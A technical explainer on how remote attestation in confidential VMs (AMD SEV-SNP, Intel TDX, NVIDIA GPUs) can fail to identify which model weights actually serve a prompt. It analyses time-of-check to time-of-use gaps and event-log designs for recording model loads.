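# Time-of-check to time-of-use gaps between attested measurements and the model actually serving

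## What attestation measures, and when the model is loaded

Remote attestation lets a remote party check what software a server started with before trusting it with data or secrets. The server's processor hashes the software at start-up and signs the result with a key rooted in the chip, and a verifier compares the hash with the value it expects. Several AI services now use attestation so that clients can send private prompts to a machine without trusting whoever runs it. Whether it also identifies the model that answers depends on the order of the start-up steps, because the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are usually loaded after the software has been hashed.

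The machine is normally a confidential virtual machine (confidential VM), whose memory the processor protects from the host that runs it. "Host" here means the hypervisor (the software that creates and schedules virtual machines), the storage, and the operators outside the VM. The two main technologies are AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, and both are designed on the assumption that the host is hostile. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a hostile host can still pause, snapshot or migrate the VM, choose which physical memory backs it, inject interrupts, and control every device attached to it. It can also refuse to run the VM. The host cannot read the VM's memory or registers, which the processor encrypts with a key the host never holds, and the hardware detects attempts to swap or replay memory pages.

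Disks and networks are on the host's side of this line. Asad and colleagues note that when a confidential VM reads from a disk, it gets whatever the host-controlled device returns, and direct validation is generally impossible. Any check on the data has to come from software inside the VM.

A confidential VM that serves a language model goes through roughly these stages from power-on to the first generated token. The inference engine in the table is the program that loads the weights and produces answers; vLLM is a common one.

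| Stage | What happens | What covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | The host fills the VM's first memory pages, chiefly with firmware | Launch measurement |
| Boot | The firmware starts the kernel, with its command line and initial file system | Launch measurement, through a table of hashes (AMD); runtime registers (Intel) |
| System start | The kernel mounts the main file system and starts services | Nothing, unless earlier software checks it |
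| GPU check | Software in the VM verifies the GPU's own report | GPU report: device, firmware, mode |
| Model load | The inference engine reads the weights from disk or network | Nothing, unless earlier software checks them |
| Copy | The weights cross an encrypted link into GPU memory | Nothing that identifies them |
| Serving | A prompt arrives and the model generates a token | Nothing that identifies the model |

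### Launch and boot

The host chooses what goes into the VM's initial memory, so it could put anything there. What it cannot do is misstate the contents, because the processor keeps a hash of them. On SEV-SNP this hash, the launch digest, comes from the AMD Secure Processor, a small separate microcontroller on the chip. For each page it combines the digest so far with a hash of the page, the address where the page will sit, the page's type and its access permissions, and then hashes the combination. In outline:

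new digest = SHA-384( old digest, SHA-384(page), address, type, permissions )

Changing one byte, moving a page or loading the pages in a different order changes the final digest. A page of secret keys differs at every launch, but the digest includes only its address, not its contents, so two launches of the same image produce the same digest.

Intel's equivalent is MRTD, a register that holds the measurement of a trust domain, Intel's term for a confidential VM. *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023) describes how the register is filled. The host adds each memory page through the TDX module, an Intel-signed program that runs in a protected processor mode. The register takes in a hash of the page's address and then hashes of its contents, in blocks of 256 bytes. A last call finalises the register, and nothing can extend it afterwards.

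The initial memory usually holds little besides the virtual firmware, the program that finds and starts the operating system. A typical SEV-SNP launch measurement therefore covers the firmware but not the operating system or its files (Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues, *SoK*, 2025). The KVM Forum talk *Securing Linux VM boot with AMD SEV measurement* describes the attack this allows. The host starts a VM with genuine firmware and a malicious kernel. The processor measures the firmware, the VM's owner sees the expected value and approves the launch, and the firmware then fetches the malicious kernel from the host and runs it.

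The remedy, called measured direct boot, adds a short table to the initial memory with hashes of the kernel, the kernel command line and the initial RAM disk (the small file system from which the kernel starts up). The secure processor measures the table along with the firmware, and the firmware checks each file against the table. The secure processor never hashes the kernel itself, but if the host swaps the kernel, the firmware's check fails unless the host also changes the table, which changes the launch digest. This protection is optional. QEMU, the program that commonly runs the VM on the host, adds the table when *kernel-hashes=on* is set and otherwise leaves an empty page in its place.

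Intel's firmware instead hashes the kernel, boot parameters and initial RAM disk as it loads them and adds the results to runtime measurement registers, which running software can extend but not overwrite. A verifier that compares only MRTD checks the firmware but nothing loaded after it.

An operator can extend the chain beyond the launch digest. The white paper on Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), revised in October 2026, describes a launch digest that covers the firmware, kernel, command line and initial RAM disk. The initial RAM disk contains a hash of the main file system and checks the file system against it. The main file system contains an agent that verifies the application containers and other files that arrive later. The hardware provides assurance only for the first layer, and each later layer relies on the one before it. Asad and colleagues write that without such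 a chain, the launch digest omits everything loaded after boot, including file systems mounted from disk and code downloaded over the network.

### The signed report

Once the VM is running, software inside it can request an attestation report. On SEV-SNP, the report is about one kilobyte and contains the launch digest, the VM's policy (including whether debugging is allowed), the versions of the processor's firmware and microcode, an identifier for the chip, and a signature that chains to AMD's root certificate. On Intel TDX, the processor first produces a report that only the same machine can verify. An Intel-supplied program, the Quoting Enclave, then checks the report and signs it as a quote, which a remote party can verify. The quote contains MRTD, the values of the runtime registers, and a measurement of the TDX module.

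A newly signed report can contain an old measurement. If a VM has been running for a month, the launch digest in its report is the one the hardware finalised a month earlier.

A valid signature shows that genuine hardware issued the report, provided the signing keys are safe. Asad and colleagues cite researchers who chained firmware flaws on first-generation SEV-SNP chips to extract the seed from which those keys are derived. With that seed, an attacker can forge reports. Even when the signature is genuine, the verifier has to compare the digest with a value it has reason to trust. A match establishes only which software started, and an image with a backdoor also yields a valid report.

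Both formats also reserve 64 bytes for data supplied by the software inside the VM. On Intel machines, this is typically a nonce that makes the report unique, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*. Because a hash fits in 64 bytes, the field can also commit to larger data, such as a connection's public key or a document of claims. *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes that the measured server compute a digest of the weights it has loaded and bind that digest into the evidence, in this field or elsewhere.

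The hardware does not interpret those bytes. Its signature shows that software in this VM submitted them. A malicious server could submit the hash of a model it never loaded, so a verifier can trust the digest only if it has examined the measured server's code.

### What the GPU's report adds

Large models run on GPUs, whose memory lies outside the CPU's protection. Since NVIDIA introduced a confidential computing mode with its Hopper generation, a client can examine evidence for the VM and the GPU together. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes this evidence on Intel machines as a TDX quote for the VM and an attestation report for the GPU.

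NVIDIA publishes few details of how the GPU's side of attestation works, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs it on an H100 by intercepting traffic between the software and the device. A verifier inside the confidential VM first checks the certificate chain from a key fused into that particular GPU up to NVIDIA's root. It then fetches a signed report that identifies the driver and firmware versions and contains 64 records, each holding the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. It downloads NVIDIA's reference values for those versions and compares them with the records. If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state.

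So the evidence concerns a genuine device, its firmware and its mode of operation, but does not identify the weights in GPU memory. Gu and colleagues do not make this point, but it follows because NVIDIA issues the reference values by driver and firmware version, and a record that varied with each customer's model could not match them. The timing of the check also supports this inference. Meta's VMs check the GPU during boot and shut down if the check fails. In the deployment that *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes, vLLM starts only after the GPU check has succeeded, so there is no model on the GPU to measure during the check.

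### The weights arrive

Once the system is running and the GPU has been accepted, the inference engine opens the weight files from an attached disk or after downloading them. These files can take up hundreds of gigabytes. For a benchmark, Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs models in confidential VMs, packaged a small Gemma model at 549 MB, GPT-OSS-120B at 183 GB and Kimi K2 at 554 GB.

The engine reads the files into the VM's memory and copies them to the GPU. The GPU cannot access the VM's private memory, so software in the VM encrypts the data into a shared buffer, and the GPU decrypts it and checks its integrity on the way into protected memory. The encryption and integrity check are meant to stop the host from reading or altering the weights in transit. The check confirms that the GPU received what the VM sent, but not that the VM sent the right weights. Gu and colleagues could not assess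 the path that ordinary GPU programs use, because NVIDIA keeps that software closed. Once the weights are in GPU memory, the engine no longer uses the files on disk. When a prompt arrives, the engine runs it through the weights in GPU memory and returns the first token to the client.

The launch measurement could in principle include the weights, but it seldom does, partly because they are so large. SEV-SNP measures initial memory in 4 KB pages, with one command per page, so Kimi K2 would need more than 130 million commands to a small microcontroller before the VM could run its first instruction. TDX measures memory in 256-byte blocks, and the same model would fill more than two billion of them. AMD's secure processor hashes so slowly that one advantage of the hash table is not having to use the processor to hash even a kernel.

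Operators also want one image to serve many models. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) recommends that the program inside the protected environment be a generic loader that does not depend on particular weights or architectures. The image is not confidential, so it cannot contain a proprietary model in readable form. The weights stay encrypted in ordinary storage, and a key service releases the decryption key after checking an attestation report. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes the same arrangement. The report must therefore be produced before the weights are decrypted. It shows the model's owner that an approved loader is requesting the key. A client who requests a report from the same VM an hour later gets the same launch measurement, which does not record which key the VM received or which files that key decrypted.

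Including the weights in the measured image would also make updates harder. Akkus and Rimac note in *duet* that any change to software in a measured image requires rebuilding the image, relaunching the VM and convincing users to trust the new measurement. Models and system software also change on different schedules. Meta releases its base image weekly to pick up kernel fixes, but updates its models as needed, with approvals that last for months. If the image included the weights, every kernel fix would require shipping hundreds of gigabytes again, and every new model would require a new launch measurement.

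### Which model produced this output?

Clients of such a service have ordinary reasons to want to know this. Tinfoil mentions providers that silently serve a quantized version of a published model, with its numbers stored at lower precision to save memory, or that shorten the context window when traffic is heavy.

Suppose an operator launches two confidential VMs with the same firmware, kernel, command line and file system, on the same type of machine. Both run a generic loader. The first finds model A on its attached disk; the second finds model B, a cheaper substitute. Write *I* for the contents of initial memory and *W* for the weights. The launch measurement is a function of *I* alone:

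*M* = *f*(*I*)

*W* does not appear in it, so both VMs report the same *M*. The two reports may differ in the chip identifier and the signature, but in nothing that depends on the model, and both GPUs match the same reference values. In terms of probability,

P(*M* | model A) = P(*M* | model B)

and a verifier who thought A and B equally likely before seeing the report should think them equally likely afterwards.

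The equality fails only if something in *I* treats the two models differently, for example a loader that contains the hash of A and rejects any other file. Tinfoil builds its service this way, with a hash in the kernel command line and dm-verity, a Linux feature that checks each disk block as the VM reads it. The generic loader in the example has no such check, so it serves whichever of A or B the disk supplies, under the same valid report.

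## The gap between check and use, defined

A time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) fault occurs when what a program checks changes before the program uses it. This is an old problem in computing, and files give the simplest example. Suppose an ordinary user asks a program with administrator rights to write to a file. The program checks whether the user has permission to write to the file at that path, then opens the path. Between the two steps, the user replaces the file with a link to the system's password file. The check was correct when it was made, but the program now overwrites the password file. The usual remedy is to open the file first and then check the open file instead of its name, so that the check and the use concern the same object.

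In attestation, the check is a measurement, and the use happens when a client relies on it. A client who later relies on a launch measurement assumes that nothing relevant has changed since launch. On a model server, the client also relies on files loaded after launch.

The check-to-use gap is any way in which the model that answers can differ from the model that the measurement covered. Write *W*(*t*) for the weights that produce the client's answer, where *t* is any moment during the computation, and *h* for the hash of the model the client expects. The client wants to know that

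hash( *W*(*t*) ) = *h*

At best, the client has a hash that some software took of some copy of the weights, on some machine, at an earlier time. The copy, the machine and the time can each differ from the ones the client cares about.

### Load-time guarantees

Bratus, D'Cunha and colleagues made this argument about an older technology in *TOCTOU, Traps, and Trusted Computing* (2008). In trusted computing, a separate security chip, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), stores the measurements. The machine hashes each program just before loading it and adds the hash to a register in the TPM. When the TPM later signs the register, the signature covers the program as it was when loaded. Bratus and colleagues conclude that the architecture gives only load-time guarantees. It relies on the program staying unchanged in memory but does not enforce this.

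They demonstrated the problem on a small login program. After the machine had measured and loaded it, a kernel module changed one instruction in the running copy's password check from "jump if equal" to "jump if not equal". The program then accepted any wrong password, while the TPM's register kept its expected value. Unloading the module restored the original instruction, so a later measurement would not have detected the change. In another version of the attack, they left the measured bytes intact but changed the page tables, which map a program's addresses to physical memory, so that the victim's addresses pointed to different memory and the processor no longer ran the measured bytes.

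They proposed that the memory hardware catch any write or remapping that affects measured memory. In a prototype, the Xen hypervisor stood in for this hardware. When it detected tampering, the prototype added a random number to the TPM register, so the register no longer matched the expected value. The prototype did not cover direct memory access (DMA), by which devices write to memory without going through the page tables. It also did not stop malicious input that misdirects unmodified code.

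Measuring again while the program runs does not fully solve the problem either. Kovah, Kallenberg and colleagues point out in *New Results for Timing-Based Attestation* that Bratus and colleagues dealt only with the gap between loading and running, and that an attacker can also evade a runtime measurement. To do so, the attacker must know when the measurement is about to start, have an unmeasured place to hide during it, and be able to return soon afterwards. An operator who serves a cheap model and reloads the advertised one whenever a client requests a new hash would meet all three conditions.

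Most current attestation still checks a machine once, typically at boot, and gives no continuous assurance after that, according to *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026), a draft led by the US research organisation MITRE.

### A formal definition

*On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes, Rattanavipanon and colleagues, 2020) formally defines the problem for small embedded devices such as sensors. A verifier sends the device a random challenge, and protected code on the device returns a keyed hash of the device's program memory, computed with that challenge. Malware that erases itself before the challenge arrives leaves no trace in the response. If the verifier checks an electricity meter once per billing cycle, an attacker can run software that reports false readings for most of the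 cycle, then restore the genuine software just before the check.

The definition takes the form of a game between the verifier and an attacker:

1. The verifier chooses a start time *t*₀.
2. The attacker gets full control of the device's software and can run the attestation code at will.
3. At a later time *t*ₐ, the attacker receives a challenge.
4. The attacker wins by producing a response that the verifier accepts as proof of the expected contents *E*, although the memory differed from *E* at some moment in the interval.

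With *R*(*t*) for the contents of the attested memory at time *t*, the attacker's winning condition is

Verify(response, challenge, *E*) = 1, and *R*(*t*) ≠ *E* for some *t* with *t*₀ ≤ *t* ≤ *t*ₐ

A scheme is TOCTOU-secure if no efficient attacker has more than a negligible chance of winning. A verifier who wants to know about the past two hours sets *t*₀ to two hours before *t*ₐ. Ordinary attestation is not TOCTOU-secure because its response depends only on *R*(*t*ₐ). More frequent measurement narrows the gap without closing it. On the paper's example device, measuring often enough to catch malware that needs a million processor cycles would leave less than 22% of the processor's time for useful work.

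Their solution, RATA (Remote Attestation with TOCTOU Avoidance), has the hardware record when the memory last changed. A small module watches the write signals of the processor and the DMA controller. Whenever either one writes to program memory, the module stores the current time in a field that software cannot change; any attempt to write to that field resets the device. The field lies inside the attested memory, so the keyed hash covers it too. The verifier accepts the response only if the hash matches and

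time of last modification < *t*₀

Malware can still restore the original program, but that write updates the recorded time. For devices without a reliable clock, a second version stores the first authenticated challenge that arrives after a modification, and the verifier works out the timing from its own records. The version with a clock added only 13 lookup tables (the small logic blocks of a programmable chip) and four registers to the existing attestation design.

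A similar record would be useful on a model server. Software could hash the weights in GPU memory once, after loading, and a signed modification time would show that nobody had written to them since. But the GPU evidence that Spina and colleagues list includes no modification time for any part of memory.

Recording when a GPU's weights were last modified would take more than copying RATA's module. RATA covers program memory but not data memory, and weights are data. They share GPU memory with prompts, intermediate results and generated tokens, which change constantly, so the hardware would have to distinguish the addresses that hold weights. RATA's target devices also have only about 64 KB of addressable memory and no virtual memory, so an address always refers to the same physical location. GPUs use virtual memory, so an attacker who controlled a GPU's page tables could repeat the remapping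 attack of Bratus and colleagues, making the GPU read other weights while the originals and their modification time stayed the same.

RATA covers the period before attestation, but a client who checks a report and then sends a prompt needs to know about the period after the report. Even a perfect record of that period would have to come from an attestation made after the model answers.

### Four ways the wrong model can answer

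Suppose a client expects model A, whose hash is *h*, and someone wants the cheaper model B to answer instead. This can happen in four ways, and a defence against one may not stop the others.

**Swap before loading.** The loader reads A's file from the disk and computes its hash, *h*. The inference engine then opens the same file to load the weights. The host controls the disk, so it can return A on the first read and B on the second, which puts B on the GPU even though the hash is correct for A.

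This is the file fault again, and the remedy is similar. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a design in which several parties run a model on their private data. The system hashes the copy that is already in protected memory, and checks any data too large to keep there against the committed hash on every read. Spina and colleagues instead rely on authenticated encryption, which detects changes to an encrypted file during decryption, because hashing files of more than 100 GB at boot would take too long. Successful decryption shows that the file came from someone with the key. If the key's owner encrypts B under the same key, B will also decrypt successfully, and only a recorded digest would distinguish it from A. Spina and colleagues also recommend recording one.

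**Later load.** The engine loads A, and the client receives a report containing *h*. An hour later, without tampering or a break-in, the operator uses the engine's ordinary management interface to unload A and load B. If the software computed *h* once and kept it, later reports will still contain *h*. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* hashes the weights once, at startup, and reuses the result for every inference. It signs the hash together with a nonce, which shows that the signature is new but not that the hash is. This design is safe only if the measured software cannot load other weights. An adapter has much the same effect as a later load, since it changes the model's behaviour while A stays in place.

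**Change in memory.** The GPU holds A, but an attacker sends the engine a malformed request that triggers a buffer overflow and overwrites part of the weights. The file on disk still hashes to *h*. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) includes this attack in its threat model, along with tampering during loading and between a check on the CPU and execution on the GPU. In a confidential VM, the host should not be able to make this change. According to *PAL\*M* (2026), which describes a system for attesting properties of generative models, the VM's protection covers the GPU's memory once the host assigns the GPU directly to the VM. The change would have to come from software inside the VM or through a flaw in the hardware protection.

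In the **answer from elsewhere** case, the attested machine holds A the whole time, but the client's connection ends at a gateway in front of it. The gateway passes on the genuine report but sends the prompt to another machine, which runs B. Alternatively, the attested machine holds both models and sends the prompt to B.

Kovah and colleagues built a similar attack on their own integrity checker, which detects tampering by how long a machine takes to respond. A compromised machine forwarded its challenge to a clean one on the same network and returned the clean machine's response. Between two equally fast desktops, this added about 1.5 milliseconds to a check that took 110. When a slower laptop forwarded its challenge to the desktop, the response arrived in 111 milliseconds, faster than the 128 the laptop needed to run the check itself.

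### From a valid report to the model that answered

To get from a valid report to the conclusion that A produced the answer, a client needs five premises:

1. The report is genuine.
2. The measured software is the software that someone reviewed.
3. That software gives the engine only weights that match a committed hash, or it records every load.
4. Nothing unmeasured later changes the software or the weights.
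5. The answer came from that machine and that model.

The first two establish that known software started on real hardware. Adding the third establishes which weights the software loaded. The fourth shows that this was still true at the time of the prompt, and the fifth connects it to the answer the client received.

| Premise | What supports it | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Genuine report | The hardware's signature and the safety of its keys | A forged report |
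| 2. Reviewed software | Comparison with a trusted reference value | An image with a backdoor |
| 3. Committed or recorded weights | The code that loads them | Swap before loading; later load |
| 4. No later change | Isolation from the host, and software without exploitable flaws | Change in memory |
| 5. That machine and model | A link between the report and the answer | Answer from elsewhere |

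None of the four cases requires a forged report or a backdoored image, so checking the signature more carefully does not help with any of them. With the generic loader, for example, the first two premises can hold while the third is false.

The two options in the third premise also differ in what they do for the client. If the software accepts only committed weights, B never loads. If it just records each load, B can load and answer, and the client can find out only by reading a record that extends to the time of the answer.

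How a later load happens determines which premise fails. If the operator uses a documented function of the measured software, the third premise was false from the start, and a reviewer could have noticed. If an intruder takes over the engine and makes it load B, the fourth premise fails, though the software may have been sound when it started.

The fourth premise is probably the hardest to establish. Hardware isolation keeps the host out, but Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues (2026) write in *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations* that Linux in a TDX or SEV VM is just as vulnerable to malicious input and rootkits (malware that hides in the kernel) as Linux running directly on the machine and handling the same input. They recommend handling each untrusted input in a new process, as their own mail filter does, so that a successful attack ends with that process. If a long-lived program handles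 untrusted input, they say, something has to remeasure its running state. An inference engine is such a program, because it takes prompts from strangers for as long as it runs, and restarting it for each prompt would mean reloading up to hundreds of gigabytes of weights.

For the fifth premise, the software can put a public key in the report's free field. As Thomas and colleagues explain, the report then in effect certifies that this VM controls the key, so a client who uses that key to secure the connection knows which machine is at the other end. If that machine holds several models, the client still does not know which one answered.

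### Recent or deep corruption

Nobody can rule out every change made after a measurement. Paul Rowe, a researcher at MITRE, asked the narrower question of what an attacker must have done if all the measurements look good but the system is corrupt anyway.

Rowe (2016), in *Confining Adversary Actions via Measurement*, describes a system as a set of components, where one component can measure another or provide the environment in which another runs, as a kernel does for a program. For a component *x*, let *D*₁(*x*) be the components that measure *x* and those that provide the measurers' environment. *D*₂(*x*) contains the same kinds of dependencies for the members of *D*₁(*x*). At any time, the attacker can corrupt or repair any component except the root of trust, on which all the measurements rest. Rowe assumes that a measurement is accurate if the measurer and its environment are uncorrupted,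 and that otherwise the attacker can make the measured component appear uncorrupted.

Now suppose the system measures everything in *D*₁(*x*) before it measures *x*. If *x* is corrupt when the system measures it, and no measurement shows a problem, then at least one of these is true:

- The attacker corrupted something in *D*₁(*x*) after the system had measured it. This is a recent corruption.
- The attacker corrupted something in *D*₂(*x*). This is a deep corruption.

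Since *x* was corrupt and its measurement looked good, some component *y* in *D*₁(*x*) must have been corrupt when *x* was measured. The system had measured *y* earlier. If *y* was sound then, the attacker corrupted it between the two measurements, which is the recent case. If *y* was already corrupt, its own measurement failed to detect this, so some component in *D*₂(*x*) that *y*'s measurement depended on was corrupt too, which is the deep case.

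The order of measurement affects how much time an attacker has to corrupt a component that measures others. In Rowe's example, a virus checker scans a computer, and another component checks the virus checker. If that component checks the virus checker before the scan, an attacker has to corrupt the virus checker in the short time between the check and the scan. If the scan comes first, the attacker can corrupt the virus checker months ahead, let it report that the computer is clean, and repair it just before it is checked.

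The theorem applies to a model server on which the processor measures the firmware, the firmware checks the kernel and the loader, and the loader hashes the weights. Here *x* is the weights, *D*₁(*x*) contains the loader and the kernel, and *D*₂(*x*) contains the firmware. If the loader reports *h* when B is in memory, the attacker must have corrupted the loader or the kernel after their check at boot, or else corrupted the firmware.

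But "recent" can mean a long time on such a server. Rowe notes that the label fits best when the higher-level measurements happen after attestation starts, because the attacker then has little time. A model server checks its kernel and loader at boot. If it loads a new model after running for a month, a corruption at any point in that month counts as recent, and the engine may have been processing untrusted prompts the whole time. The theorem also applies only to the state of the weights when the loader hashes them. For the period after that, Rowe advises keeping the time between measurement and trust decision short.

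Some attackers can exploit even a short interval between check and use. Thomas, Rowe and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot both corrupt a component within the attestation window and time the attack to the attestation. They write that measuring the lower layers first would be pointless against an attacker who could do both.

A remote client also cannot watch the measurements happen, so it has to infer their order from the evidence. *Principles of Layered Attestation* (Rowe, 2016) shows that signed TPM registers do not always reveal this order, especially if the attacker has corrupted a component that writes to them. Rowe proposes a way of bundling the measurements that largely solves this problem. If such a bundle shows no corruption, either the system measured the lower layers first or the attacker had to carry out a recent or deep corruption.

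## Runtime measurement registers and event logs

The launch measurement is final before the VM starts to run, so it can't show which models the server loads later. To prove which ones were loaded, an operator can record them in runtime measurement registers. For each event, such as loading a kernel or a set of weights, software in the VM adds a hash to a register and an entry to a readable event log. The hardware signs the register but not the log, so a verifier checks the log by recomputing the register's value from it. If the result doesn't match the signed value, the log is wrong or incomplete.

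A client can use the log to detect that the operator loaded model B, but not to prevent it. Detection works only if the log records every load.

### The extend operation

Intel TDX gives each confidential VM four such registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3, each 48 bytes long. As Cheng and colleagues describe, all four start at zero, and software cannot write a value of its choice into them. It can only ask the TDX module to extend one:

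new value = SHA-384( old value || event hash )

Here, || joins two byte strings. The event hash is also 48 bytes long and is normally the SHA-384 hash of whatever the software is recording. Because each new value depends on the old one, the register's value depends on every event since launch and on their order.

| Register | Usual contents |
|---|---|
| RTMR0 | Data and configuration of the virtual firmware |
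| RTMR1 | Kernel, boot parameters and initial RAM disk |
| RTMR2 | Applications that run on the operating system |
| RTMR3 | Reserved |

These roles are conventions, and the extend operation works the same way on all four registers. None is reserved for model weights, so an operator who wants to record weights has to pick a register, and the verifier has to know which one.

Programs in the VM reach the registers through the operating system. Linux has exposed the TDX registers as files since version 6.16, according to the Linux kernel documentation (2025). Reading a runtime register's file returns its current value, and writing to it extends the register. The kernel rejects any write that is not exactly 48 bytes. The register does not record which program wrote to it, so trusting a log entry requires trusting all the software that could have made it.

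### Loading A, then B, then A again

Suppose only a measured loader uses the register RTMR3. Before loading a model, the loader hashes the weights and extends the register with the result. Here *a* and *b* are the hashes of models A and B, and H is SHA-384.

| Step | Event log | RTMR3 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | empty | *R*₀ = 0 |
| Load A | *a* | *R*₁ = H(*R*₀ \|\| *a*) |
| Load B | *a*, *b* | *R*₂ = H(*R*₁ \|\| *b*) |
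| Load A again | *a*, *b*, *a* | *R*₃ = H(*R*₂ \|\| *a*) |

Model A is in memory after the first load and again after the third, but *R*₃ differs from *R*₁. To hide B, the operator would have to return the register to *R*₁. Extending is the only operation available, so the operator would need a 48-byte value *x* such that

H(*R*₃ || *x*) = *R*₁

Nobody knows a practical way to find *x*. Guessing would take on the order of 2³⁸⁴ attempts, and if SHA-384 behaves like a random function, there is about a 37% chance that no such *x* exists.

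Restarting the VM resets the register to zero, and loading A then produces *R*₁ again. This value is accurate because the new VM has loaded only A. The restart also destroys any key that existed only in the old VM's memory, so a client whose connection relied on that key has to establish a new one. The register therefore covers one run of one VM, not the operator's whole service.

The verifier checks the log by replaying it. *TPMSpy* (Lacko and Švenda, 2026) describes the procedure for a TPM, whose registers work the same way. The verifier checks the signature on the register values, compares each log entry with the hashes of known components, and recomputes the registers from the entries. In the example, a verifier who receives *R*₃ and the log *a*, *b*, *a* starts from zero and extends the register three times. If the operator deletes *b* from the log, the verifier gets H(H(0 || *a*) ||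 *a*), which does not match *R*₃. Moving *b* to the end or sending only the first entry also produces a mismatch.

Replay protects only what the event hashes cover. Log entries often include a readable description, and if the hash doesn't cover it, the operator can label the entry *b* "model A" and the replay still succeeds. Either the verifier has to ignore the label and compare the hash with a trusted value for A, or the event hash has to cover the description too. *PS-UIE* (Mao and Chang, 2026), a design for AMD machines, does the second. It hashes each whole record, including its number, event type, object digest and the decision taken, and extends a register with that hash.

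Replay also verifies the order of events only within a single register. Lacko and Švenda note that if two consecutive events go to different registers, swapping them leaves both register values unchanged. An operator who recorded base models in RTMR3 and adapters in RTMR2 could not prove whether an adapter was added before or after the base model changed. Recording both in one register would preserve the order.

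### When the log is complete

A successful replay shows only that the log matches the register. Proving that every load reached the register requires a separate argument, by induction.

Call a program a *recording* program if, before it loads anything, it extends the register with the hash of exactly what it is about to load. Make three assumptions:

1. The software covered by the launch measurement is a recording program.
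2. Any program loaded later that can itself load things is also a recording program.
3. Nothing new enters the machine except through a load by a program that is already running.

At launch, there have been no loads and the log is empty, so it is complete. Suppose the log contains the first *n* loads. By the first two assumptions, the running program that performs load *n* + 1 is a recording program, so it extends the register before it loads anything, and the log then contains the first *n* + 1 loads. The log is therefore complete after any number of loads.

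A verifier can check the first two assumptions from the evidence itself. The launch measurement identifies the first software, each log entry identifies what came next, and the verifier can compare them all with programs that someone has reviewed. Suppose X is the first program loaded that is not a recording program. The program that loaded X was a recording program, so it added X's hash to the register before X ran, and X cannot remove it. The log may omit everything X did, but it must still include an entry for X, and a verifier who accepts only reviewed programs will reject the machine at that entry.

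The order of recording and loading matters because a program that runs before it is recorded could suppress its own log entry. Weights are data and cannot do this, but if the engine recorded them only after loading them, B could answer prompts for a while without appearing in the log.

The argument fails if any of its assumptions is false. The simplest example is a generic loader that appears in the launch measurement or the log but extends no register when it loads weights. The operator can switch from model A to model B and back as often as desired, and every replay of the log will succeed. A log without model entries does not mean that the server loaded no models, so the verifier has to know from the loader's code that it records each load.

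Lacko and Švenda compared the measurements that real systems record with those described in their documentation. Their tool, TPMSpy, captured every extend command sent between a virtual machine and its emulated TPM. They tested versions 245 to 258 of systemd, the program that starts services on most Linux systems, booting each version 1,000 times on the NixOS distribution. The captured commands generally agreed with the logs, but the documentation was less reliable. One component had been measuring the kernel command line since 2016, but the documentation didn't include this until 2021. On a Fedora 43 system set up for extended measurements, two measurements they expected from the documentation never appeared, including the one of the kernel command line.

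They also found that some systemd components and the kernel's file-hashing subsystem extended TPM registers but kept their log entries in separate files, so a verifier who receives only the main log cannot reproduce those registers. The verifier can at least see that mismatch, whereas a measurement that never happened causes none. TPMSpy cannot find such omissions by itself either, because an unmeasured component produces no command for it to capture.

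A compromised kernel defeats even a carefully written loader, because the loader's requests to extend a register pass through the kernel. An intruder who controls the kernel can discard the request to record B and report success to the loader. The intruder can also extend the register with *a* while B loads, creating a false entry that passes replay. Everything recorded before the break-in stays in the register, but the break-in itself may leave no entry. An exploit that corrupts memory is not a load, so the third assumption fails.

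How likely this is depends partly on how well the VM's software resists an intruder. In *Confidential Space Security Assessment* (2025), Pey, Gazdag and Costa of the security firm NCC Group reviewed a Google service that runs customers' containers in confidential VMs, here on Intel TDX. They found no major vulnerability in the design and seven low-severity issues. The kernel's lockdown feature, meant to prevent unauthorised changes to the running kernel, had no effect because of another setting. The kernel could check signatures on its modules but did not require them. Most processes ran as root, the account with full privileges.

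Pey and colleagues rated an escape from the container as a low risk because each VM runs a single container, which already has access to the confidential data. That reasoning is sound for secrecy but less reassuring for an event log, because an intruder who escaped from the program being logged would reach the software that keeps the log.

**An old report** can mislead a client even when the server's software is sound. Suppose the client obtains a report after the first load. The report contains *R*₁, the log contains *a*, and the replay succeeds. The loader then records *b* and loads B. The VM's log is complete, but the client has only the beginning of it, and *R*₁ does not show whether more events followed. A new report with a fresh nonce would contain *R*₂ and reveal the change.

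A report from after the third load shows that B was in memory at some point between two loads of A, but not which prompts B answered. The loader could timestamp each entry, but Cheng and colleagues list the VM's time among the inputs that a hostile host can manipulate. A count of the requests served so far would be safer, provided the event hash covers it.

### What each platform provides

Ortiz (2024), in *tsm*, a proposed Linux kernel change, listed Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) and the RISC-V design CoVE alongside Intel's TDX as architectures that let a VM extend registers after launch. On Arm, the Realm Initial Measurement corresponds to Intel's MRTD, and the Realm Extensible Measurements correspond to the runtime registers. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, write that the Arm registers, like Intel's, can only be extended, but they knew of no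 commodity hardware with CCA at the time.

Linux now handles Intel's and Arm's runtime measurement registers through a common interface. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Measurement Registers*, a driver supplies each register's name, current value, size and hash algorithm, along with flags indicating whether software can read or write it. A loader written for this interface should need little change to move from Intel to Arm. The verifier still needs different code for each, because the signed reports have different formats.

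AMD SEV-SNP has no runtime measurement registers. Rezabek and colleagues compare the platforms and find that AMD's provides only a launch digest. An operator who wants a runtime log there usually adds a virtual TPM, a software version of the security chip. TPMs have 24 registers. By convention, registers 0 to 7 are for the platform, and 8 to 15 are for the operating system and its services.

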